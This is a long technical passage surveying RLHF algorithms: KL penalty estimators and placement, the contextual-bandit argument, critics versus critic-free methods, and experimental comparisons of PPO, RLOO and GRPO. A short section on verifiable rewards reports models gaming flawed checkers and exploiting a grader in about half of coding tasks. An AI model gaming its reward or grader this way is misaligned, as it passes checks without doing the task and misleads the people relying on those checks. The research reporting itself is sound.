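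This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's choices. RLHF's objective contains the reverse KL divergence, KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), which averages over the policy's choices. Unlike k3, k2 has a biased value but a correct gradient in the loss, −ln u ∇ log π_θ.

In the two-token example, the derivatives with respect to the first token's logit are:

| Estimator and placement | Expected derivative |
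|---|---|
| True value | 0.235 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.235 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.235 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.200 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.035 |

k3 in the reward gives the reverse gradient minus the forward one, and the two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out these errors in several open-source programs and in GRPO's published pseudocode. It also gives the best policy under a forward penalty: π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy can differ greatly from RLHF's intended solution. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of one in a million, the reward model overrates it by 1 point compared with every alternative, and β is 0.1. The best policy picks this token 2% of the time under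 the reverse penalty and 90% of the time under the forward penalty. This happens because k3's weight in the loss, 1 − u, can't exceed 1 however rare the token is under the reference, whereas k1's weight is about 13.7 for this token once its probability reaches 0.9.

The opposite problem arises for tokens that are far less likely under the policy than under the reference. If a token has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference, k3's weight is −199 and k1's is −5.3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model from GRPO's developers, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such weights. Its solution is to multiply k3 by the probability ratio ρ_t. Even when ρ_t is 1, its gradient adds the missing term, k3 ∇ log π_θ. The total weight is then k3 + 1 − u, which equals k1. For the token with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, this is 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69.

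### The effect on later tokens

That correction is complete for one token but not for a whole response, because each token also affects the prefixes that follow it and so the size of later penalties. Suppose three tokens have log-ratios of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2. The policy gradient weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, which gives 1.8, 1.7 and 1.2. A token-by-token penalty in the loss, even with the right gradient for each token, gives weights of only 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2. PPO with λ = 1 includes the later penalties because they are part of the reward that follows each token. RLOO gives all three tokens a weight of 1.8, which produces the same gradient on average because penalties from before a token add only noise.

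These errors matter more when the policy is far from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient led to similar rewards at similar divergences. They then trained the same kind of model only to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two distributions starting far apart. In that experiment, k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse divergence, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it and whole-response gradients reduced it faster.

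### A Comedy of Estimators

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether the placement of the KL penalty affects the trained model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems with checked answers, using RLOO's baseline, five responses per prompt and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Placement | Training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
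| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. In another test on Qwen, the team put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term. Both k1 and k3 then beat k3 in the loss alone, which is good evidence that the improvement comes from the gradient rather than some peculiarity of k1.

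However, the same β can constrain the policy by different amounts depending on where the penalty is placed. Higher values of β lowered the scores under both stable placements, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it constrained the policy more. Comparing the placements at equal KL divergence would settle this. The experiments also used no learned reward model, so they don't show which placement better prevents over-optimization.

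The penalty had a different benefit in asynchronous training, where responses come from older policies. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle with Dr. GRPO. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it at β = 0.005. None of the placements gives an unbiased gradient in asynchronous training.

### A later test with GRPO

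*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting k1 in the reward under GRPO made training collapse on all three Qwen3 models tested. This seems to contradict the results above, but the likely explanation is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which neither RLOO nor Dr. GRPO performs. When all the responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only in their penalties, and the division turns these small differences into a full-sized update whatever the value of β. The paper argues more generally that a penalty inside the normalized reward is not equivalent to one outside it, because GRPO's implicit objective for pass-or-fail rewards, 2 arcsin √p, is not linear.

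The FRPO method computes GRPO's advantage from the original rewards, then subtracts from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No penalty | k3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
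| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO was clearly better only on the largest model, and k3 in the loss was slightly better on the mid-sized one. The correct gradient is a sensible default, but its measured benefit varies too much to say how large it is.

k2 has had less testing. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three estimators in the loss for models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of left to right. k1 and k3 made training unstable, while k2 kept it smooth, as its correct gradient would suggest.

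### Why runs with verifiable rewards often drop the penalty

If a program can check the answer, a correct response earns its reward however far the policy has moved from the reference model. A penalty then mainly slows learning, and the reference model takes up memory. Shah and colleagues found that using no penalty gave their best results on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

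This reasoning depends on the checker being sound. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a flawed checker. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

A KL penalty is a crude remedy for reward hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that exploited the grader in 49.8% of coding tasks. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had also prevented most useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a setting in which training was already reducing the hacking on its own. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 in that setting pulled the policy back toward the base model's behavior and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

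The case for dropping the penalty does not apply to a learned reward model, whose scores become misleading as the policy moves away from the reference policy. RLHF therefore needs some limit on total drift, such as a penalty, a fixed divergence budget or early stopping. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, runs with different random seeds then end at the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

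### Comparing optimizers at equal divergence

An algorithm that reaches a higher proxy score may have done so by moving further from the reference. A fairer comparison plots the true reward against the divergence from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) did this for a sentiment task in which the true reward was known. Its method, DPO, trains directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Across 22 runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved more true reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. That version of PPO had no proxy to exploit, so it must have done worse because it optimized less well.

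Over-optimization also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula, d (a − b ln d), to win rates from DPO and related methods.

Divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of only about 5.9, and PPO needed far more divergence for the same improvement. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. They conclude that divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization between methods, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

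Training procedures that optimize the same objective can still produce different policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines resetting the reference model to the current policy during training. In theory, k rounds with KL weight β end at the same policy as one round with weight β/k. The reward model's scores agreed with this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

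None of these studies compares PPO, RLOO and GRPO by true reward at equal divergence. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) comes closest to measuring the drift. It reports a final divergence of 0.78 for GRPO and 0.43 for PPO, with competitive rewards for GRPO, but does not match the two on divergence. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave models an extreme reward for following a fixed template, and found GRPO the most resistant and RLOO the most vulnerable. The paper attributes RLOO's weakness to its precise leave-one-out advantages. That can't be the reason, because subtracting the full group mean gives the same advantages up to a constant factor. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better explanation, since it keeps an extreme reward from producing an equally extreme update. RLOO also reached high rewards fastest in the smaller model, so some of its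 apparent vulnerability may just be faster optimization of a bad reward.

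## Is RLHF a contextual bandit, and what would follow?

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. The usual defense is that RLHF is a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees one context, takes one action, receives one reward and then starts afresh. On this view, the prompt is the context and the whole response, rather than each token, is the action, so there are no intermediate states for PPO's critic to evaluate.

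### The premises

Ahmadian and colleagues made this argument for RLHF in 2024. It rests on three facts about the usual setup:

1. The next state is always the current prefix plus the chosen token, so the environment adds no randomness of its own.
2. The reward model scores only complete responses.
3. The discount factor γ is 1, so a reward counts the same however many tokens come before it.

Without the third condition, γ = 1, the token-level objective would favor short responses. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 100-token response would count for only 37% of its full value at the start. When all three conditions hold, we can describe the problem using only the prompt and the finished response, without the intermediate prefixes.

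Hardly anyone disputes these facts for a single prompt and a single response, and Lambert lists much the same ones. But people disagree about which description to use. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most current training still treats each prefix as a state and each token as an action, without discounting. The more important disagreement is about what the facts imply for the critic.

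### Origins in machine translation

The bandit view is older than RLHF for chatbots. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) trained translation networks without showing them correct translations. The network produced one translation of a sentence and received a score for it, as a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") learns only what the chosen machine pays. Training on this feedback raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. Julia Kreutzer, the first author, later co-wrote *Back to Basics* with Ahmadian.

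*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) used the same kind of feedback, with simulated human ratings. "Bandit" here meant that the learner sees a score only for the output it produced. The term evidently did not rule out predicting the value of a half-finished translation, since the paper trained its network with an actor-critic method.

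Later authors gave the term its stronger meaning. *REBEL* (2024) justifies the bandit formulation by pointing out that transitions are deterministic, and notes that the number of arms grows exponentially with response length. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends the view to verifiable rewards and reduces the number of arms by grouping responses into a few "reasoning modes", such as standard ways of solving a problem. Some such structure is necessary because no learner could try so many arms one by one. The policy can generalize between arms only because it builds them from shared tokens.

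### What the premises do establish

The two descriptions have the same objective, since both maximize the average reward of complete responses. Their gradients also agree on average. Write Q(s_t, y_t) for the average final reward once token y_t has followed prefix s_t. The token-level and response-level gradients are then

E[ Σ_t Q(s_t, y_t) ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ] and E[ R(x, y) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ].

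With the prefix of a token in the second expression held fixed, averaging R over everything that might follow the token gives Q(s_t, y_t) by definition, so the two expressions are equal term by term. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, reaches this result with a longer derivation and concludes that RLHF is equivalent to the bandit problem of the translation papers.

However, this proof doesn't need deterministic transitions. If the environment inserted random text, the probability of that text would appear in the probability of the whole sequence, but it would not depend on θ, so its gradient would be zero. Whole-response REINFORCE would still be unbiased. The equality of the gradients therefore doesn't show that RLHF is an especially simple problem.

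Cai also wrongly concludes that, because the transitions are deterministic, one can maximize the old policy's advantages directly, with no limit on how far the new policy moves. The tokens are still random, so a changed policy reaches different prefixes, and this shift causes the error that TRPO's bound controls. Cai proposes an algorithm based on this conclusion but reports no experiments with it.

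The bandit view also does not settle how to correct for responses sampled from an older policy. Taken literally, it implies one importance weight per response, but *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) rejects the resulting gradient as usually intractable because these weights vary so much.

### Two tokens, one of which matters

It also does not follow that a baseline for each prefix is useless. Suppose every response has two tokens, each of them A or B with probability 0.5, and the reward is 1 exactly when the first token is A. All three premises hold. The best prompt-level baseline is the average reward, 0.5. A perfect critic also predicts 0.5 before the first token, but afterwards it predicts 1 if that token was A and 0 if it was B.

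| Response | Reward | First token, either baseline | Second token, prompt-level baseline | Second token, perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The second token has no effect on the reward, but with the prompt-level baseline its advantage is still +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the first token. Whether the second token is A or B, it gets each value half the time, so these advantages cancel on average, as they must for the gradients to be equal. In any one response they are pure noise, which the perfect critic removes without adding bias.

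The noise in the gradient estimate is as large as the signal. If each position has one logit, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The estimate for the first position is then 0.25 in every response, which is the true value. The estimate for the second position, whose token is irrelevant to the reward, is 0.25 or −0.25, while the true value is 0. If 100 irrelevant tokens follow the first instead of one, the squared length of the noise is 100 times that of the signal, and the estimate must be averaged over 100 responses to make the two equal. With a perfect critic, one response would be enough, because the irrelevant tokens would have zero advantage and add no noise.

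No real critic is perfect, and one that predicted 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B would give the second token advantages of ±0.8, which is worse than having no critic. One that predicted 0.5 everywhere would only reproduce the prompt-level baseline while requiring an extra network, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found predictions nearly that flat in practice. The example proves that the premises allow a useful critic, but not that training can produce one.

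The bandit view still allows a learned critic. *SPPO* (2026) explicitly adopts this view, treating the whole response as a single action, but still trains a value function. The function takes only the prompt as input and predicts how likely the policy is to solve the problem. This prediction serves as a baseline, as the group average does in RLOO.

### The premise about noise

The conclusion that RLHF needs no critic also requires the empirical premise that a pretrained model's gradients vary too little for a critic's variance reduction to justify its bias and added computation. Ahmadian and colleagues state this premise explicitly. Earlier researchers had found that REINFORCE failed on language because of high variance, but they had started from random or weak networks. A pretrained model's probabilities are concentrated, which should keep the variance low and also explains why clipping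 hardly mattered in RLHF.

The two-token example shows why this could matter. For a token that the policy picks with probability p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to its logit has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a fair choice and 0.0099 for a choice the policy makes 99% of the time, about 25 times less. A hundred irrelevant tokens of the second kind produce only about as much squared noise as four fair ones, so the premise is plausible for a chatbot's short answer. But the noise adds up over a response, and 10,000 such tokens produce about as much as 400 fair ones. The same model could therefore satisfy the premise on summaries and violate it on long chains of reasoning.

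A critic's drawbacks are easier to establish. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic and its optimizer at 112 gigabytes, which doubles the total. The claim that a critic adds bias is more doubtful. Ahmadian and colleagues support it with runs in which the reward fell as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. But their version with λ = 1 still subtracts a learned value for every prefix, and a critic used in this way adds no bias, so the runs are evidence against bootstrapping. They also found that REINFORCE with a simple moving average did at least as well, which is evidence against the critic itself.

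### Rewards for single tokens

Critics of the bandit view often dispute the premise that only complete responses have rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if a reward model assigns a reward to each step and people's preferences depend on the total, steps that often occur in preferred responses come to earn high rewards. The learner then gets useful signals before the response is complete, which it would not get under the bandit view.

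Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DPO Meets PPO* that such signals can make learning exponentially easier. In their model, a strong language model π* defines the rewards. The reward for a token is log π*(y_t | s_t), the reward for a complete response is the sum over its tokens, and the learner looks for the response with the highest total. Let A be the size of the vocabulary and H the length of the response, and suppose that π* gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ). A learner that sees only totals needs A^H attempts, and one that sees the token rewards needs at most A^(ξ+1). With two possible tokens, ten positions and ξ = 1, that is 1,024 attempts against 4. The second learner needs fewer attempts because, in this example, it can discard every response that begins with a given prefix once the token rewards show that the prefix has a probability below ½.

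The proposition is correct but doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes token rewards that nobody supplies in RLHF. The A^H figure also assumes a learner that infers nothing about one response from another, but a neural network generalizes across responses.

The practical method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), gets its token rewards from a DPO model. Each token earns β₁ log( π_DPO(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ), a small reward model adds a score at the end, and PPO maximizes the total with the usual KL penalty. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why these log-ratios make sense as rewards. For the policy π* that is optimal under the KL-penalized objective,

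β log( π*(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

where r_t is the token's own reward and V* is the best achievable value from a prefix, counting the penalty. The right-hand side is a token's advantage. A model that has learned the best policy from whole-response comparisons therefore contains token-level credit, even though nobody labeled a token.

In the two-token example with a uniform reference model and β = 1, the best policy picks A first with probability 0.73 and leaves the second token at 0.5. The log-ratios for the first token are ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for A and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for B, which differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do. The second token's log-ratio is 0 whichever token is chosen. An algorithm that credits each token with only its own and later rewards would therefore add no noise to the second token's update, even without a critic in the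 training loop. The DPO model already contains the values, so RTO in effect learns its critic beforehand from the comparisons.

On Llama-3-8B, RTO raised the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from PPO's 19.5% to 27.0%, and the style-controlled score on Arena-Hard from 16.2 to 20.3. Zhong and colleagues also report that RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data. These are large gains on real preference data, so they are more relevant to RLHF than most results from mathematics. But they don't isolate the effect of token-level credit, because RTO and PPO maximized different total rewards as well as distributing them differently across tokens. The totals would differ only by a constant for each prompt if the DPO model were ideal, but a real DPO model's token rewards don't add up to a real reward model's score in this way.

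Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction that standard RLHF learns its reward as if the problem were a bandit and then optimizes values token by token. That seems too strong, because a prefix has a well-defined value even when the only reward comes at the end, just as a chess position has a value before the game ends.

### Spreading the reward by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) derives token rewards from the reward model's attention weights. In a transformer, these weights determine how much each token contributes to the representation used to predict the score. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages the weights over the last layer's attention heads and divides the score among the tokens in proportion. If a response scores 2 and a token has 30% of the attention, the token gets 0.6. This takes almost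 no extra computation.

PPO reached higher average rewards during training with ABC than with a single final reward: 8.32 versus 7.21 for writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, 9.18 versus 9.03 for summaries, and 6.55 versus 5.78 for dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic judge preferred the ABC model's dialogue responses 69% of the time.

It is less clear that attention finds the right tokens. When Chan and colleagues forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, PPO with a single final reward became unstable, but spreading the score evenly over all tokens kept training stable too, and an even spread contains no information about which tokens matter. This is probably because, with λ below 1, a distant reward has little effect on the early tokens, and any spreading brings some of it closer to them. RLOO doesn't have this problem, since it gives every token the full reward. Chan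 and colleagues also acknowledge that attention weights are never negative, so the good and bad parts of a response get rewards of the same sign.

The proof that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged has a gap. It relies on a theorem about potential-based shaping, which allows adding the change in some function of the state to each reward. Here the function would have to depend on the final score and the final attention weights, and a prefix does not determine either when the remaining tokens are random. The total reward for a response stays proportional to its score. But PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward, so it leaves out the part of the score that ABC assigns to earlier tokens.

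Suppose a response can end in token A or token B. With A, the response scores 1 and the last token gets 10% of the attention. With B, the response scores 0.8 and the last token gets 90%. If ABC redistributes the whole score, the last token's reward is 0.1 for A and 0.72 for B, so PPO learns to choose B, which gives the worse response. Mixing in enough of the original final reward, which ABC allows, would prevent this. RTO's token rewards are safer in this respect because each depends only on the prefix and the token.

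### Sampling the value of a prefix

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO keeps the reward unchanged but replaces the critic's predictions before and after each reasoning step with averages over K sampled continuations (nine by default). It uses the first premise of the bandit argument, that transitions are deterministic. Since a state is only text, a program can return to any prefix by feeding it back to the model, which is impossible in most reinforcement-learning environments. The determinism used to argue that a response is a single action therefore also lets VinePPO estimate what each part contributed, with little compute by the field's standards.

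The measurements resemble the two-token example. For most steps in the solutions to MATH problems, the advantage was close to zero. In one solution, only the second step mattered, and after it the model always reached the right answer. A method that gives all steps the same advantage therefore applies most of its updates to steps that made little or no difference.

Sampled values are noisy as well. If a step is irrelevant and the policy will go on to solve the problem half the time, a prompt-level baseline of 0.5 gives the step an advantage of ±0.5. VinePPO's estimate averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(0.5/K) for K continuations per step, which is 0.71 for one continuation, 0.41 for three and 0.24 for nine. One continuation per step would therefore be noisier here than RLOO. Once the outcome is settled, VinePPO's estimates become exact, while RLOO's noise is as large as before.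 Accuracy rose in the VinePPO experiments as K increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's on the 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long on the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the result is clean evidence that better prefix values improve training. PPO's critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally count as good, and its errors grew toward the end of a solution.

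For mathematics, Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that modeling partial responses is unnecessary looks wrong, although dropping the usual critic may still have been sensible. The result may not carry over to preferences, because VinePPO was tested only on problems with checked answers. A proof can fail at one step, whereas a reward model's score for tone or helpfulness may depend a little on every sentence. The extra computation also grows with both K and the number of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, notes that feeding the text back may not reproduce the exact internal state from which the model originally continued, so the value estimates are unbiased only for the procedure that generated the continuations.

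### The optimal token baseline

One can also accept that noise is a serious problem and still do without a critic. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics with fresh responses for every update. With GRPO and RLOO, the models improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and accuracy collapsed. They attribute this to variance. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its noise builds up with length like a random walk, and the single final reward multiplies all of that noise.

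Their baseline is an average of the group's rewards that changes from one token position to the next:

B_t = Σ_i W_{i,t} R_i / Σ_i W_{i,t}

The weight W_{i,t} is the sum of the squared gradient lengths of response i's tokens up to position t. Computing these lengths exactly would take a separate backward pass for every token, so the method uses the gradient with respect to the logits instead. Its squared length is 1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)², where v runs over the vocabulary, and the probabilities in this formula are already available. When only two tokens are possible, a sampled token with probability 0.5 adds 0.5 to the weight, and one with probability 0.99 adds 0.0002. The rewards of responses in which the policy has made many uncertain choices so far therefore count more in the baseline.

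Li and colleagues compared the best score each method reached during training:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 |
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 |
| One weighted baseline per response | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| Optimal token baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 |

The first two columns are for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the last is for a 7-billion-parameter model that could run code over several turns. Groups of 4 did about as well as groups of 32 and cut the number of generated tokens by about two thirds. In the first column, nearly all the improvement comes from weighting by gradient size. Letting the baseline vary between positions clearly helps in the other two.

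The paper overstates this by calling it precise credit assignment. B_t depends on the prompt and the position but not on what a particular prefix contains. In the two-token example, all four responses have equal weights, so B_t is 0.5 at both positions and the irrelevant second token still gets ±0.5. This baseline can't remove that noise, as a critic could. The practical estimate also includes the response's own reward, with a weight that depends on the token being evaluated, which introduces a bias. Li and colleagues consider the bias negligible because it shrinks like 1/G, but that argument is harder to accept for groups of 4. Still, the results count against the premise that gradients always have little noise, and are among the better evidence that one can deal with the noise without a critic.

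### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty in the reward, every token has an immediate reward of minus β times its log-ratio. This contradicts the premise that only complete responses have rewards, but the bandit view still largely holds because the penalties add up to a single number for the response, which the shaped reward R(x, y) already includes. Ahmadian and colleagues dismiss the token-level terms as not meaningful.

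RLOO adds noise to each token's gradient by including the penalties from earlier tokens. Suppose β is 0.05 and the log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 1,000 tokens, the total penalty has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.5 × √1000, or about 0.8, which could be as large as the differences between the reward model's scores. The earlier penalties are computed exactly, so removing them doesn't require a critic, and FRPO already leaves them out. Even people who reject the rest of the token-level view can therefore make this change.

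### Conversations and tools

The premise about transitions fails when something other than the policy writes part of the text. According to *SeeUPO* (2026), a single-turn task reduces to a contextual bandit, while a multi-turn task has real transitions because a user's reply or a tool's output comes between the policy's actions. One can still treat each turn as a single action, but the task then has several actions and states.

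Ordinary RLHF avoids this by treating the conversation so far as the prompt and using the reward model to score only the next response. The premises then hold, but if a clarifying question would lead to a much better answer two turns later, the policy gets no credit for that beyond the reward model's score for the question itself.

When RLHF trains on whole conversations or tool-using episodes, the reward can depend on chance events that the policy doesn't control. Suppose a search engine finds the necessary page half the time, whatever the query, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A prompt-level baseline then gives every token in the episode an advantage of ±0.5. A critic that conditions on the search result can remove this noise from the advantages of later tokens. At λ = 1, even a perfect critic can't remove it from the advantages of earlier tokens, because the search happens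 after them. RLOO remains unbiased if the loss excludes the tool's tokens, but it compares episodes that may have little in common after the first search.

The critic's task also becomes harder, because each state within a turn differs from the last by one token, while between turns a whole block of outside text arrives at once. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that this irregularity adds noise to a token-level critic's training, and estimates advantages for whole turns instead. Sampling prefix values becomes harder too, because feeding the text back restores a chain of thought but not the earlier state of a database that the agent has changed or a user who has replied.

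## How do critic-free methods compare with PPO in experiments?

Training a critic is worthwhile only if it improves the policy more than using the same resources to sample extra responses. An ideal experiment would therefore give PPO and the critic-free method equal resources and tune both equally well. Hardly any published comparisons do both, which explains much of the disagreement among their results.

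### What a critic costs and what a group costs

Training a 7-billion-parameter critic takes 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, because memory has to hold the gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights. A frozen network needs only 2 bytes per parameter. If all four of PPO's networks have 7 billion parameters, they take up about 252 gigabytes before processing any text. RLOO and GRPO need only three of these networks, which take up 140 gigabytes, or 44% less. When a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, none of these methods needs a reward model or a reference model, and the total falls to 224 gigabytes for PPO and 112 for RLOO or GRPO.

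Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that RLOO used 50% to 70% less memory than PPO in the company's TRL library. RLOO also ran twice as fast with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Some of the speedup may come from the memory saving. TRL's PPO code follows that of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who report in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) that they had to keep the reference and reward models in CPU memory to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors.

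A group baseline has its own drawbacks. It covers fewer prompts for the same number of responses, and training has to wait until a whole group is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the policy keeps changing during that wait, the finished responses become more out of date.

A critic adds proportionally less to the total computation when responses take more computation to generate. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) estimated that generation took about 80% of GRPO's processor time when they trained agents to use a computer terminal. In such cases, a critic can reduce the total computation if it lets the policy learn from fewer responses.

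### The founding comparison on preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to act as helpful and harmless assistants. For each task and base model, all policy-gradient methods optimized the same learned reward model. GPT-4 then judged the outputs for 1,000 test prompts against human-written summaries or, for dialogue, against the responses that labelers had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and the average length of the Llama model's answers.

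| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Tokens per answer, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

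RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The rows between them help locate the source of this lead. The token-level policy gradient, which keeps PPO's critic as a baseline but drops clipping, the probability ratio and bootstrapping, beat PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards added 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and moving from that average to groups of four responses added another 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8.

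On Llama, most of the lead over PPO therefore came from changes that kept the critic. Bootstrapping is the most likely reason PPO trailed, because removing clipping alone had made little difference, while the reward fell at each step as λ went from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

Comparing the token-level policy gradient with REINFORCE is the most direct test of the critic, because only the first has one. On Pythia they practically tied. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences of 0.3 and 1.5 points could easily be chance, and even the 3-point difference on Llama is not conclusive. A good critic should have done better than REINFORCE's baseline, a moving average that ignores the prompt. Either the critic's predictions were poor, or the extra noise from the crude baseline did little harm.

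RLOO's further gain seems to favor the first explanation, because its better baseline helped, but the number of responses also changed. Ahmadian and colleagues say that RLOO with two samples uses half the sampling budget of a rival method with four, at the same number of steps. So RLOO with four samples probably trained on four times as many responses as PPO, and some of its lead would come from the extra data.

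### Problems with the PPO baseline

PPO's answers in the Llama dialogues were barely a sentence long. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." RLOO's answer began with the same sentence, then explained the cause and recommended stretching gradually. GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful response, which would naturally favor the longer one. The five policy-gradient methods rank in the same order by win rate on this task as by response length.

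GPT-4's judgments can't fully explain PPO's weaker results, since PPO also scored lower on the reward model it was trained to optimize. Tuning was only slightly unequal, with two learning rates tried for PPO and three for RLOO, and all the methods ended up using the same one. DPO's 30-point lead over PPO on Llama is stronger evidence that the PPO baseline was weak. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO was slightly ahead of DPO on several benchmarks in other experiments, which used the Tülu models.

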